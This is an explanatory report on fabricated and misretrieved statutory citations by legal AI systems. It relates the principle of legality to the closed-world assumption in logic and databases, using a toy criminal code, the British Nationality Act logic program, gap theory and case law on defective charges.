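# Invented and Misretrieved Statutes in Legal AI: The Principle of Legality and the Closed-World Assumption

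## What are the principle of legality and the closed-world assumption?

The principle of legality is the rule that punishment, and in many legal systems any act of public power, must have a basis in existing law. A court that convicts someone of theft has to point to a provision (an identifiable unit of enacted law, such as an article, section or paragraph) that made theft an offence before the act took place. The closed-world assumption is a rule of inference from computer science that treats a statement as false if a complete store of facts does not contain or imply it. For example, a traveller who finds no 9:40 train in a full timetable can conclude that none runs.

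The principle of legality and the closed-world assumption developed separately, but both apply to software that cites law. Lawyers, courts and public offices now use AI systems to find and quote statutes. These systems sometimes cite provisions that no legislature enacted, or real provisions that have nothing to do with the case. The principle of legality clearly rules out a conviction under an invented provision, and checking a complete list of the law would immediately show that the provision doesn't exist. A real but irrelevant provision is harder to classify.

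### No punishment without law

Lawyers usually quote the criminal-law version in Latin as *nullum crimen, nulla poena sine lege* (no crime and no penalty without law). Parts of the principle go back to Rome, but its present form comes from the Enlightenment. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that judges are only the mouth that pronounces the words of the law. Cesare Beccaria applied this idea to criminal justice in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), arguing that only the legislator may fix penalties and that a judge who goes beyond the fixed penalty inflicts a second punishment of his own making. The French revolutionaries, who distrusted their judges, put the rule into Article 8 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen in 1789. Paul Johann Anselm von Feuerbach, the German jurist who drafted the Bavarian Criminal Code of 1813, put the principle into Latin and gave it another justification.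 He thought that criminal law works by threatening people, and that a threat cannot deter them unless it has been published.

European lawyers, German ones above all, now split the principle into four demands:

- Written law (*lex scripta*): the offence must stand in an enacted text, so custom cannot support a conviction.
- Prior law (*lex praevia*): the text must have been in force when the person acted.
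- Certain law (*lex certa*): the text must describe the conduct and the penalty precisely enough for people to foresee what is punishable.
- Strictly applied law (*lex stricta*): a court may not stretch a provision to a case outside its wording, however similar the case looks. Lawyers call this stretching analogy.

Article 103(2) of the German Basic Law, the country's constitution, states the principle of legality in one sentence. An act is punishable only if a law defined it "as a criminal offence before the act was committed". The German lawyer Simon Pschorr reads the article as strictly requiring certainty from the legislature, placing a matching prohibition on the courts, and barring punishment based on custom or retroactive law.

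The French *Penal Code* sets out the same requirements in several articles. Article 111-3 rules out punishment for a felony or misdemeanour "whose ingredients are not defined by statute", and its second paragraph applies the same rule to penalties. A regulation is enough for petty offences, so "written law" in France includes some texts that parliament never voted on. Article 111-4 states, "Criminal legislation is to be construed strictly." Article 112-1 requires the law to predate the act, except that a new, milder provision also applies to earlier acts if there has been no final conviction.

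Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits convicting someone of an act that was not an offence under national or international law when they committed it. It also prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. States may not suspend the article even in war. According to the *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the article goes further than its wording suggests, in that only the law can define a crime and courts may not extend criminal law to the accused's disadvantage, for instance by analogy.

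The Convention, though, makes a weaker demand for written law than Article 103(2) does. "Law" in Article 7 includes case-law, so an offence needs no statute behind it. England could hardly have signed otherwise, since murder in English law still has no statutory definition. In *Artikel 7 EMRK, Common Law und die Mauerschützen*, Ambos criticises this, arguing that Article 7 rests on a common-law view of legality and falls short of Article 103(2). Checking citations against a list of enacted provisions therefore suits German criminal law better than English, because such a list represents German criminal law more fully.

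The requirement of certainty also has limits. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that general laws often leave doubt about borderline cases, so long as a provision is clear in the large majority of cases. A law can also be foreseeable even if people need a lawyer to work out its consequences. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996) the Court held that a supermarket manager, with proper advice, should have realised that he risked prosecution for unlawfully selling medicinal products. What counts as foreseeable is still disputed. The Court's *Article 7* page lists a judgment of 29 October 2026, *Lo Sicco v. Italy*, about a conviction for the allegedly unforeseeable offence of external participation in a mafia-type association.

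When the Court reviews a conviction, it asks whether a legal provision in force at the time of the act made that act punishable, and whether the sentence stayed within the provision's limits. A conviction can fail this test because no such provision existed, or because the national court applied a real provision that covered something else. In *Başkaya and Okçuoğlu v. Turkey* (1999), the national courts had sentenced a publisher to prison under a provision that applied to editors-in-chief. Although the provision was real, the Court found that extending its penalty to a publisher by analogy violated Article 7.

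### A legal basis for public bodies

Many constitutions extend the idea beyond punishment. Article 20(3) of the German Basic Law binds the executive and the judiciary to law and justice, and Article 104(1) allows the state to restrict a person's liberty only under a formal law and by the procedures in it. Under German administrative law, an authority may not act against a statute, and it may not burden a citizen unless a statute empowers it to. So an office that wants to close a restaurant must find a provision that gives it the power to do so. Without one, it may not close the restaurant, however sensible the closure would be.

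The administrative version is less strict than the criminal one. It leaves officials discretion in how they use their powers, and it applies most strictly to measures that burden someone and less strictly to subsidies and other benefits. But it makes citing a provision a routine part of government. Even the legislature has a duty to cite. Under Article 19(1) of the Basic Law, a law that restricts a basic right must name the right and the article that contains it.

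British and Australian lawyers also use "principle of legality" for a presumption that parliament does not mean to override fundamental rights unless its statute makes this clear. This report does not use the term in that sense.

### The closed-world assumption

A legal code lists what is forbidden and mostly leaves out what is allowed. Databases are similar. An airline's database lists the flights that exist and omits the far larger number that do not. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, worked out what follows from such omissions in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a paper he presented in 1977 and published as a book chapter in 1978. He wrote that if he finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, he will conclude that the flight does not connect the two cities (Reiter, 1977).

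That conclusion does not follow in ordinary logic. Reiter showed this with an example of a school with four teachers, *a* to *d*, and three students, *A* to *C*. The database contains four facts: *a* teaches *A* and *B*, *b* teaches *B*, and *c* teaches *C*. Asked who does not teach *B*, a person reading the list would answer *c* and *d*. A system that accepts only what it can prove from the database returns nobody, because the database contains no negative facts. To get the obvious answer, someone would have to enter all eight pairs of teacher and student that do not go together, and in a real database the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones.

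The remedy is to add the negative facts by rule. Write $DB$ for the store, and call a statement a basic fact if it ascribes a property or a relation to named things with no "not", "or" or "if" in it. The closed-world version of the store is then

$$\mathrm{CWA}(DB) = DB \cup \{\neg P : P \text{ is a basic fact and } DB \nvdash P\}$$

where $DB \nvdash P$ means that $P$ does not follow from the store. In words: for every basic fact that the store does not imply, add its negation. The test is whether the fact follows, which is broader than whether someone has typed it in. If the store contains the rule that a supplier of a part also supplies its subparts, then the supply of a subpart may follow without an entry of its own. Nobody has to write the added negations out, either. To find who does not teach *B*, a program can take the list of all teachers and strike out those who provably do.

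Under the open-world assumption, by contrast, whatever a store does not contain or imply is unknown. Imielinski (1999), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a review with the same title as the paper, credits Reiter with seeing that these are two "equally reasonable" ways to read a database. Which one fits depends on the database, because the closed-world reading, as Reiter stressed, presumes total knowledge of the domain. If the school were unsure whether *a* teaches *C*, the missing entry would not show that *a* does not teach it.

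The closed-world assumption is a claim about the store. Programming languages such as PROLOG handle "not" by computing with the store, using a closely related procedure called negation as failure. The program tries to prove $P$ and accepts "not $P$" if every attempt ends without success.

The two can differ, as a small legal case shows. Suppose a store contains the rule that anyone who takes a thing without the owner's consent commits theft. It also records that Ben took a thing, but has no entry about consent. In ordinary logic, it follows that the owner consented or Ben committed theft. Neither half follows on its own, so Reiter's rule adds the negation of both, and the store now contradicts itself. Reiter noticed this problem in a store that contains only "$Pa$ or $Pb$", and proved that it cannot arise in a consistent store of Horn clauses. Roughly, these are rules of the form "if all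 these things hold, then this one follows", with no "not" among the conditions and no "or" in the conclusion.

A PROLOG program would meet no contradiction. It would look for consent, fail to find it, and conclude that Ben is a thief. A court that reasoned this way would convict him because the file doesn't mention consent. Any legal decision depends on both the provisions and the facts of the case. A state can at least try to list all its criminal provisions. Nobody can list everything that happened, and criminal courts deal with gaps in the evidence by other rules, such as the burden of proof. The principle of legality resembles a closed-world assumption about the provisions only.

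### A code with three offences

The entire criminal law of an imaginary town consists of three articles. Article 1 punishes anyone who takes another person's movable thing intending to keep it. Article 2 punishes anyone who damages another person's thing. Article 3 punishes anyone who enters a property after the occupant has forbidden it. Anna takes a bicycle that a neighbour left in the street, rides it for an hour and puts it back undamaged. The court has established these facts and that she never meant to keep the bicycle. Is the ride punishable?

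In symbols, with $r$ for the ride, the code consists of three rules:

$$\mathrm{Takes}(r) \wedge \mathrm{MeansToKeep}(r) \rightarrow \mathrm{Punishable}(r)$$
$$\mathrm{Damages}(r) \rightarrow \mathrm{Punishable}(r)$$
$$\mathrm{EntersForbidden}(r) \rightarrow \mathrm{Punishable}(r)$$

Anna took the bicycle, but none of the other conditions holds, so no rule applies and $\mathrm{Punishable}(r)$ does not follow. Its negation does not follow either, because each article gives a sufficient condition for punishment and none rules out other grounds. Under the open-world assumption the answer is therefore "unknown", since the ride might be punishable under a text that is not in the store.

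Under the closed-world assumption, the lack of a proof that $r$ is punishable lets us add $\neg\mathrm{Punishable}(r)$, and Anna goes free. The principle of legality gives the same result for the same reason. Each of the three articles gives a condition under which an act is punishable, and the principle adds that an act is punishable only if one of them covers it.

This reasoning depends on the three articles being the whole criminal law. If the town also had a traffic statute with an offence of unauthorised vehicle use, and the clerk had forgotten to put it in the store, the closed-world assumption would give a definite but wrong answer. Real legal systems have many such statutes, and some also have judge-made offences.

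### Language models and two wrong answers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. It produces the number of an article in a statute the same way, without checking it against a source unless someone has connected the model to one. Retrieval-augmented generation is a common way to make that connection. The system searches a collection of documents, such as a database of statutes, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, but it can still cite something that none of them contains.

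Suppose the town's prosecutor asks such a system about Anna, and it answers that Article 4 punishes the unauthorised use of a vehicle, but there is no Article 4. This is a fabricated provision, which means a cited provision that no legislature enacted, or invented wording attributed to a real one. An example of invented wording would be if the system cites Article 1, which exists, but misquotes it as punishing anyone who "takes or temporarily uses" another person's thing.

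The system might instead quote Article 1 word for word and call the ride theft. Article 1 would then be a misretrieved provision, meaning a real provision cited for a matter it does not govern. The term applies whether the provision came from a search or from the model's memory. A court that followed this advice would convict Anna under an article that does not cover her act, much as the Turkish courts did with the publisher.

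Different checks catch these answers. An existence check tests whether the cited provision, with the quoted wording, is in a register, meaning an official, dated collection of provisions. The date matters because the law in force on the day of the act decides the case. This check is the plainest form of closed-world inference, since it treats anything missing from the register as not law, and its reliability depends on how complete the register is. It would catch Article 4 and the doctored quotation but pass the accurate quotation of Article 1. Catching that one requires an applicability check, which tests whether an existing provision governs the case and supports the claim made. After looking up the article, somebody has to compare its conditions with what Anna did.

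Engineers can also use constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to strings from an approved list as it writes the answer. The model could then never cite "Article 4", but it could still choose Article 1. Researchers measure how often a system goes wrong by comparing its citations with a gold provision, the one that the makers of a test have verified as correct.

There is no correct provision to cite for Anna's ride, so the prosecutor needs the system to abstain, which means answering either that no provision applies or that it cannot tell. "No provision applies" is a closed-world answer, justified only if the system has the whole code. A system given three articles, with no indication of whether there are more, should give the open-world answer, "I cannot tell."

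## How far is enacted law a closed world?

Suppose the town's prosecutor gives the AI system the whole criminal code. The system can now answer that no provision covers Anna's ride, and the court acquits her. The neighbour then sues her for an hour's bicycle hire. The town's civil code, which the court also has in full, requires people to pay for things they agreed to hire and to compensate others for damage. It has no provision about someone who uses a thing without an agreement and returns it undamaged.

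Two kinds of closure are easy to confuse in this lawsuit. Closure of provisions means that a provision missing from a complete register does not exist, so the court can conclude that the civil code contains nothing about Anna's situation. To dismiss the neighbour's claim, the court would also need closure of consequences, which means that whatever the law does not forbid is permitted, so nobody owes money unless a provision imposes the debt. A complete register does not establish this second kind of closure.

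### Gaps in the law

The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin tested closure of consequences in *Normative Systems* (1971). They treated a legal system as a set of norms that attaches solutions to cases. Their method for finding gaps is to combine the relevant properties into all possible cases and check whether the norms settle each one. In the town's civil code, the relevant properties are agreement and damage, which give four cases. The code settles the three in which there was an agreement, damage or both. Anna's case has neither, so the code attaches no solution to it. Alchourrón and Bulygin call this a normative gap.

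The usual way to deny such gaps is the maxim that everything not forbidden is permitted. Verenich (2017), in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, sets out the two philosophers' distinction between two meanings of "permitted". An act has weak permission if no norm forbids it, and strong permission if some norm allows it. For a system of norms $S$ and an act $a$:

$$\text{weak permission: } S \nvdash \mathrm{Forbidden}(a)$$
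$$\text{strong permission: } S \vdash \mathrm{Permitted}(a)$$

With weak permission, the maxim means only that acts $S$ does not forbid are acts $S$ does not forbid. This is true of every system, even an empty one, and it decides no case. With strong permission, the maxim means that $S$ contains a permission wherever it lacks a prohibition. This would close every gap, but it is false of the town's civil code, which neither forbids nor permits Anna to keep her money.

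Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who wrote the *Pure Theory of Law*, thought that the legal order has no such gaps. If no norm obliges Anna to pay, the court applies the law by dismissing the claim. On his view, judges who complain of a gap are really objecting to the result. Verenich quotes him on cases where applying the law would be "so absurd and unjust" that the judge assumes it does not apply. Alchourrón and Bulygin call these axiological gaps, in which the law has a solution but lacks an exception it ought to contain. Kelsen is probably right about many of the gaps that judges complain of. But he assumes that a court must dismiss a claim when no norm supports it, which is the point in dispute.

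Joseph Raz, who also denied that the law can be truly silent, tried to defend this step. He argued that if one person claims a service from another and no law gives the claimant a right to it, the claimant has no such right and should lose. Raz thought this followed from what "permitted" and "not prohibited" mean. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, objects that a statement true by definition cannot settle a dispute. He adds that if judges have a duty to reject unsupported claims, the duty must come from a social source, such as an authority's command. This second objection seems stronger. Many legal systems may impose the duty, but if Navarro is right, logic does not impose it on all of them. Bulygin (2002) likewise calls the completeness of a legal system an empirical question.

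According to *Mind the (Legal) Gap*, Ruiz Manero and Bayón later replied that a legal system is indirectly complete because its norms of adjudication are always complete. The norms addressed to citizens may not settle the question of Anna's debt, but other norms still govern what the judge does with the lawsuit. Even if that is right, those norms do not necessarily require the judge to dismiss the lawsuit.

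Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, judges can be prosecuted if they refuse to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. They must reach a decision, but the article does not specify which way. In 1892 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, let a merchant recover the price of fertiliser from a landowner whose tenant had used it without paying. No text governed the claim, and the court relied on the equitable principle that nobody may enrich himself at another's expense. A general rule on unjustified enrichment entered the Civil Code only in 2016. Before then, anyone who searched the code and concluded that no such claim existed would have been wrong.

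Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code gives courts fuller instructions. If no provision applies, the court must decide by customary law or, if there is none, by the rule it would make as legislator. It must also follow established doctrine and case law. So if Anna's town had this article, its court could not reject the neighbour's claim merely because the code does not mention it. It would have to work out a rule for unauthorised use and apply it.

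Closure of consequences can fail even when a provision exists. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in general words their open texture. He thought drafting could never remove it entirely, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided in advance what they would want in each. A program that stores a list of vehicles and treats everything else as "not a vehicle" would give a definite answer about roller skates, but that answer would come from whoever wrote the list, since the legislature never considered the question.

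### Why criminal law comes closest to closure

Criminal law has the kind of rule that Navarro asks for. The principle of legality requires a court to acquit when no provision covers the act. Constitutions and codes enact this requirement, so it is a substantive rule rather than a tautology. Verenich notes that legal systems do not need a strong closure rule, but names *nulla poena sine lege* as an exception for criminal law. The Swiss Civil Code requires courts to fill gaps, while Article 1 of the Swiss Criminal Code allows punishment only for an act that a statute expressly makes punishable.

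The ban on analogy against the accused makes this closure effective. Without it, a court could treat an unlisted act like a similar listed one, and even a complete list of offences would do little to limit what it could punish. In 1899 the German Reichsgericht, then the country's supreme court, held that tapping electricity was not theft because electric current is not a "thing". The legislature created a separate offence the next year. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction of a dentist who had tampered with his electricity meter, because it considered electricity a "good". Both countries had the principle of legality, but their courts differed over how broadly to read an existing word, so Hart's problem remains even where the list of offences is closed.

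In criminal law, the closed-world assumption also applies only to punishment. Anna's acquittal does not show that she was entitled to take the bicycle, and she may still owe her neighbour money.

The default is reversed for German officials, who may not burden a citizen unless a provision authorizes it. The maxim "whatever is not permitted is prohibited" describes the position of officials under French and German law much better than that of citizens. Verenich reports that people often associate the maxim with continental legal systems. That seems too broad, since Article 5 of the French Declaration of 1789 provides that nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid, or force anyone to do what it does not order.

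### Law that no legislature enacted

The closed-world assumption is easier to justify for provisions. A provision exists only because a legislature, or a body it authorised, enacted it, so a full list of enactments includes every provision. But provisions are only part of the law. English judges defined murder and developed the offences of perverting the course of justice and conspiracy to defraud. Statutes regulate some of the penalties for these offences but do not define them. A program that treated conduct as lawful whenever no provision defined it as a crime would wrongly classify murder as lawful.

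In *Knuller v. DPP* (1972), the House of Lords held that English courts no longer have the power to create new offences. The set of offences is therefore closed to additions by judges, though some offences are defined in case law rather than statute.

Even when a statute defines an offence, people may need case law to know what it covers. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the Greek courts had convicted a Jehovah's Witness under a loosely worded statute against proselytism. The European Court of Human Rights found that the conviction violated his freedom of religion but not Article 7. It held that published and settled Greek case law had supplemented the statute's wording, so he could have known what was punishable.

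English common law had long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The applicant in *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995) raped his wife in September 1990, and the English courts abandoned the immunity in 1991, while his case was pending. The European Court found no violation of Article 7. It held that judges may gradually clarify criminal liability from case to case if the result fits the essence of the offence and people could reasonably foresee it. A register of statutes from September 1990 would have shown that rape was defined as "unlawful" intercourse without consent, but not whether "unlawful" still protected husbands.

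Checking whether a cited section exists works just as well in England as in Germany, because Parliament either enacted the section or did not. But an English lawyer who finds no applicable section still has to search the case law.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

To test how far a program could treat a real statute as a closed world, a group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that PROLOG can run (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*). They chose this Act partly because it was relatively self-contained and had no case law when they began in summer 1983. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules.

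Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother was a British citizen or settled in the country. Call such a father or mother a qualifying parent. In simplified form the rule is

$$\mathrm{BornInUK}(x) \wedge \mathrm{BornAfterStart}(x) \wedge \mathrm{QualifyingParent}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Citizen}(x)$$

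To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from that conclusion and tries to establish each condition. If a fact is missing, such as Peter's date of birth, it prompts the user for it. Vague conditions were harder to handle because the Act does not define phrases like "good character". The group had the program treat such conditions as met and state them in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". A person then has to decide whether the open-textured phrase applies.

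Negation as failure worked well for exceptions. Section 11(1) gives citizenship to a class of people, and section 11(2) excludes some of them. The program tries to prove that a person is excluded and, if every attempt fails, treats the person as not excluded. Sergot and colleagues found this natural, and it was adequate in most places where formalizing the Act required a "not".

It went wrong with abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". The group's first version of the rule therefore included the condition "not [the baby was not born to a qualifying parent]". Suppose the police find a baby at a railway station in 1984 and nobody knows who the parents are. If the program handles both uses of "not" as negation as failure, it proceeds as follows:

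1. It tries to show that the baby has a qualifying parent, and fails because it has no information about either parent.
2. From this failure it concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent.
3. The rule applies only if the program cannot reach that conclusion. It has just reached it, so the rule does not apply.
4. The program does not recognise the baby as a citizen under section 1(2).

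This is the opposite of what the Act intends. Write $Q$ for "the baby has a qualifying parent". The two ways of dealing with a missing fact are then

$$\text{negation as failure: if } DB \nvdash Q, \text{ infer } \neg Q$$
$$\text{section 1(2): if } DB \nvdash \neg Q, \text{ infer } Q$$

The group repaired the rule by requiring the program to establish from positive information that the baby was "not born to a qualifying parent". The program must identify both parents and show that neither of them qualified. If either parent is unknown, it cannot do this, and the baby becomes a citizen. The group also noticed that if someone later identifies the parents and neither qualified, the program has to withdraw the baby's citizenship. The drafters had apparently not foreseen this, and the Act contains no provision for it.

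*Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) also compares the principle of legality with the closed-world assumption, in a short passage. Its first example is that a court may not recognise a fact, such as a birth, that nobody has officially registered. It then adds the presumption of innocence and *nullum crimen*, and connects all three with negation as failure. But the first two concern facts, and a legislature can choose whether an unproved fact is presumed true or false, as it did for abandoned babies.

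### Declaring a list complete

Even for provisions, there must be some reason to believe that a program's list is complete. Sergot and colleagues warned that negation as failure would be unsafe if there were a way to become a British citizen outside the Act. They also called it "notoriously difficult" in law to find every provision that might bear on a case.

Kowalski returned to this problem in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. Under a rule such as section 1(1), someone is a citizen *if* certain conditions hold. Negation as failure adds that someone is a citizen *only if* one of the stored rules applies, whether or not the legislature meant that. In section 37(4), however, the Act itself states such a restriction, providing that nobody shall have the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject "otherwise than under this Act". Kowalski proposed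 that programs should follow this model. Someone would have to declare the rules for a given term complete before the program could infer that the term does not apply from its failure to prove that it does.

Under the principle of legality, an act is punishable only if the law makes it so. The principle therefore works like a standing closed-world declaration for the word "punishable", but a programmer cannot use it to determine whether the database contains every provision.

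A program's consistency does not show whether its rules are complete. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models and a rule engine made by their own company, Aethis, on 225 scenarios. These covered British immigration requirements, an invented statute on spacecraft and invented insurance terms. The engine's answers matched the encoded rules every time. The language models also did well on simple alternatives, but in March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 spacecraft scenarios wrong because it mishandled exceptions to exceptions. By April it got only one wrong. The engine's perfect score shows that it applies the encoded rules reliably, but if the people who encoded them had left out an exemption, the engine would have left it out too.

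In *AppeaLLM*, Wais, Prior and Chen (2026) set out to mimic a closed-world environment for predicting court decisions. A complete set of statutes would not be enough to make that environment closed, because judgments also depend on facts and interpretation.

For a tool that cites statutes, the closed-world assumption is sound on the narrower question of whether a particular legislature had enacted a particular provision by a particular date, if the register contains every provision in force on that date. Real registers do not always meet this condition. Where only written law can support a conviction, a complete register can also justify the answer that an act is not punishable. To reach that answer, someone has to establish that no provision in the register covers the act, which takes more than searching for one article number.

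## Is an invented provision a different kind of error from a wrong one?

Other errors lie between the invented Article 4 and the misapplied Article 1 in Anna's case. A system might cite an article that the town repealed last year, or one from the next town's code.

The table lists six errors, starting with the most fabricated. The Chinese examples come from *LexAgentHallu* (2026) by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, which tests legal AI agents. The Saudi examples come from Alrajeh's *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which tests LLMs on data-protection law.

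| Error | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| No such provision | Article 1300 of the Chinese Civil Code, which ends at Article 1260 | Fabricated |
| Real number, invented wording | Article 1 of the town's code, quoted as punishing anyone who "takes or temporarily uses" another person's thing | Fabricated |
| Repealed or not yet in force | Article 32 of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law, cited after an amendment repealed it | Between |
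| From another country, or of the wrong rank | Welsh coronavirus regulations used to charge someone in England; a deadline from the Saudi implementing regulations cited as part of the statute | Between |
| In force, but on another subject | Article 1062 of the Chinese Civil Code, on joint marital property, cited for joint marital debts | Misretrieved |
| Right article, wrong paragraph | Article 142, paragraph 2, cited in place of paragraph 1 | Misretrieved |

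The last column depends on two sets of provisions. Let $E$ be everything that a legislature or authorised body has enacted anywhere, and $R$ the provisions in force where and when the act took place. For a citation $p$, taken together with the wording attributed to it, and a case $c$:

$$\text{fabricated: } p \notin E$$
$$\text{between: } p \in E \text{ but } p \notin R$$
$$\text{misretrieved: } p \in R \text{ but } p \text{ does not govern } c$$

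An existence check rejects anything outside $R$, so it doesn't show whether a missing article was repealed or invented. Ovcharov (2026) met this problem in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* when he checked AI answers about Ukrainian law. One cited article had a number within its code's range but appeared in no edition of the legislation registry. It looked like a repealed provision, but he could not confirm that it was.

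Errors of rank fit the scheme least well. The Saudi law leaves some deadlines to implementing regulations, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. A model that cites an article of the statute for this deadline has, strictly speaking, invented wording for that article. But the deadline is real law, so the correction is to keep the rule and change the source. A citation to the wrong paragraph also changes class, from wrong to fabricated, if the paragraph doesn't exist, as when a model cites the fifth paragraph of an article that has two.

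### Different names for the same errors

Researchers use "fabrication" in conflicting ways. Alrajeh uses it for a wrong but existing article, and calls an article number outside the law's range "invention". Her "fabrication" therefore corresponds to a misretrieved provision, although her overall fabrication rate also includes nonexistent and repealed articles. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) uses "fabrication" for an authority that does not exist and "misrepresentation" for one that exists but does not support the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) labels citations as correct, wrong or non-existent, but its discussion uses "fabrication" for both kinds of failure. If a model mostly picks real but irrelevant articles, its fabrication rate can be high under one definition and very low under another.

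Some studies divide the errors more finely. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, separates citations of laws that are not in the statute book from citations of nonexistent sections of real laws. It excludes citations that cannot be checked against its collection, such as a section of a repealed law whose text is missing. Ovcharov lists fabricated provisions, outdated provisions and provisions from the wrong legal system as separate forms of hallucination.

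Researchers also disagree about how to classify invented wording. Zhou and colleagues group provisions that the model describes inaccurately with provisions that do not apply to the case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which takes its categories from court cases about hallucinated citations, treats misquotation as a separate error.

### Validity and applicability

Legal theorists distinguish whether a norm exists from whether it applies to the case, though citing a norm implies both. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen defined "validity" as "the specific existence of norms". In his example, a thief escapes and the judge cannot punish him, but the rule against theft remains valid for both of them.

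According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, a norm is valid in this sense only within a system that is in force in a given place and time. Repealed and foreign provisions are hard to classify because whether they "exist" depends on which place and date we choose. Article 1300 of the Chinese Civil Code, by contrast, does not exist for any place or date.

*Presupuestos y consecuencias de la aplicabilidad* (Navarro 2022) divides the second question into two parts. A norm is internally applicable to the cases it regulates. For example, Article 1 of the town's code is internally applicable to takings with intent to keep. A norm is externally applicable if judges must or may use it to justify a decision. The two usually coincide, but Navarro argues that neither guarantees the other. The Argentine provision on homicide regulates every killing of another person,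 yet judges must not apply its penalty to someone who killed in self-defence. Conversely, the Argentine Civil Code requires judges to apply the rules on sale to barter contracts wherever its chapter on barter has a gap, even though a barter is not a sale.

Suppose a model cites an article on sales in a dispute about barter. The article is real, and another norm may make it applicable even though it seems to cover the wrong subject. Even a foreign provision can apply. Navarro, Orunesu and colleagues (2004) point out in *Applicability of Legal Norms* that judges sometimes have a legal duty to apply norms from outside their own legal system, as when a German court decides a contract dispute under French law. No such norm could make the town's Article 4 applicable, because there is no text for a judge to apply.

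Jorge Rodríguez, who co-wrote the 2004 paper, has since argued that the two kinds of applicability always coincide, so that judges must apply a norm exactly when it regulates the case. He and Navarro therefore disagree about a statute that has been passed but is not yet in force. Rodríguez holds that it does not regulate the case, while Navarro holds that it does but that a higher norm forbids judges to apply it. Both treat the statute as existing, so on either view it differs from an invented one.

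These distinctions support the view that the two errors differ in kind. If the prosecutor cites Article 1 against Anna, her lawyer can answer by ordinary legal means, such as pointing to the words "intending to keep it", finding out when the town adopted them and asking what the drafters meant. The prosecutor might reply that someone who keeps a bicycle for an hour has kept it. That is a bad argument, but it is about a law that the town had the power to enact and did enact.

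Article 4 has no author and no date. Nobody can work out what "unauthorised use" means in it, because no legislature meant anything by the phrase there. Anna's lawyer can only reply that the article does not exist, and if she is right, there is nothing more to discuss. This argument only partly applies when invented wording is added to a real provision. Article 1 has an author and a date, and only the added words lack them.

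### Wrong citations in criminal charges

Prosecutors cited wrong, repealed and nonexistent laws long before language models existed. If inventing a provision is a different kind of error from citing the wrong one, we might expect courts to forgive only the wrong citation.

In the United States, a federal indictment must cite the provision the defendant allegedly violated. Under Rule 7(c)(2) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a wrong or missing citation is no reason to dismiss the charge or reverse a conviction unless it misled the defendant and thereby caused prejudice. The Department of Justice's *Citation of the Statute Violated*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors, explains that when the rules came in, the law did not treat the citation as part of the indictment, and the description of the offence was what mattered.

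Federal appeals courts have applied the rule to several of the errors in the table. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction for falsely identifying wildlife even though the government had cited the wrong part of the penalty section. In *United States v. Malicoate*, the charge described infringing copyright in sound recordings but cited a subsection about copying copyrighted works in general. The court did not believe this had misled the defendant.

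The rule also covers outdated law. In *United States of America v. Robert Edward Cook* (1969), the Third Circuit let one count stand although it cited a statute that was not in effect at the time of the offence. In *Angel Daniel Paz Morales v. United States* (1960), the indictment cited the 1939 tax code instead of the 1954 code. The corresponding sections described the same offence in practically identical language, so the court held that the mistake was harmless.

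The rule's wording would also cover an invented section number. It excuses omitting the citation altogether, and a number that refers to nothing gives a defendant little more information than a blank. These courts therefore ask whether the charge described a real offence and whether the defendant knew what to answer, not whether the cited provision exists. In each of these cases, the mistaken number stood in for a real provision that was in force.

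### Convictions for offences that do not exist

Without such a provision, courts are much stricter. Nathaniel Yazzie pleaded no contest in New Mexico to attempted child abuse by negligence. The state has statutes on both attempts and child abuse. But an attempt requires intent to commit the crime, while negligent child abuse requires only recklessness, so the two cannot be combined. In *State of New Mexico v. Office of the Public Defender* (2025), the New Mexico Supreme Court vacated the conviction, although Yazzie had died during the appeal.

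The court reasoned that only the legislature may create crimes, and that a trial court acts without jurisdiction when it accepts a plea to a nonexistent one. A defendant therefore cannot waive the objection, even by agreeing to the plea. The court listed similar rulings from Wisconsin, South Carolina, New York, Louisiana and Michigan. In a similar decision reported by Indiana Courts (2014), the defendant had waived his objection by not raising it at trial, but the court added that convicting people of crimes that do not exist violates due process.

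An existence check would not have helped Yazzie, because both statutes were real. The lawyers had combined them into an offence that did not exist. A language model could make the same mistake with two accurate citations.

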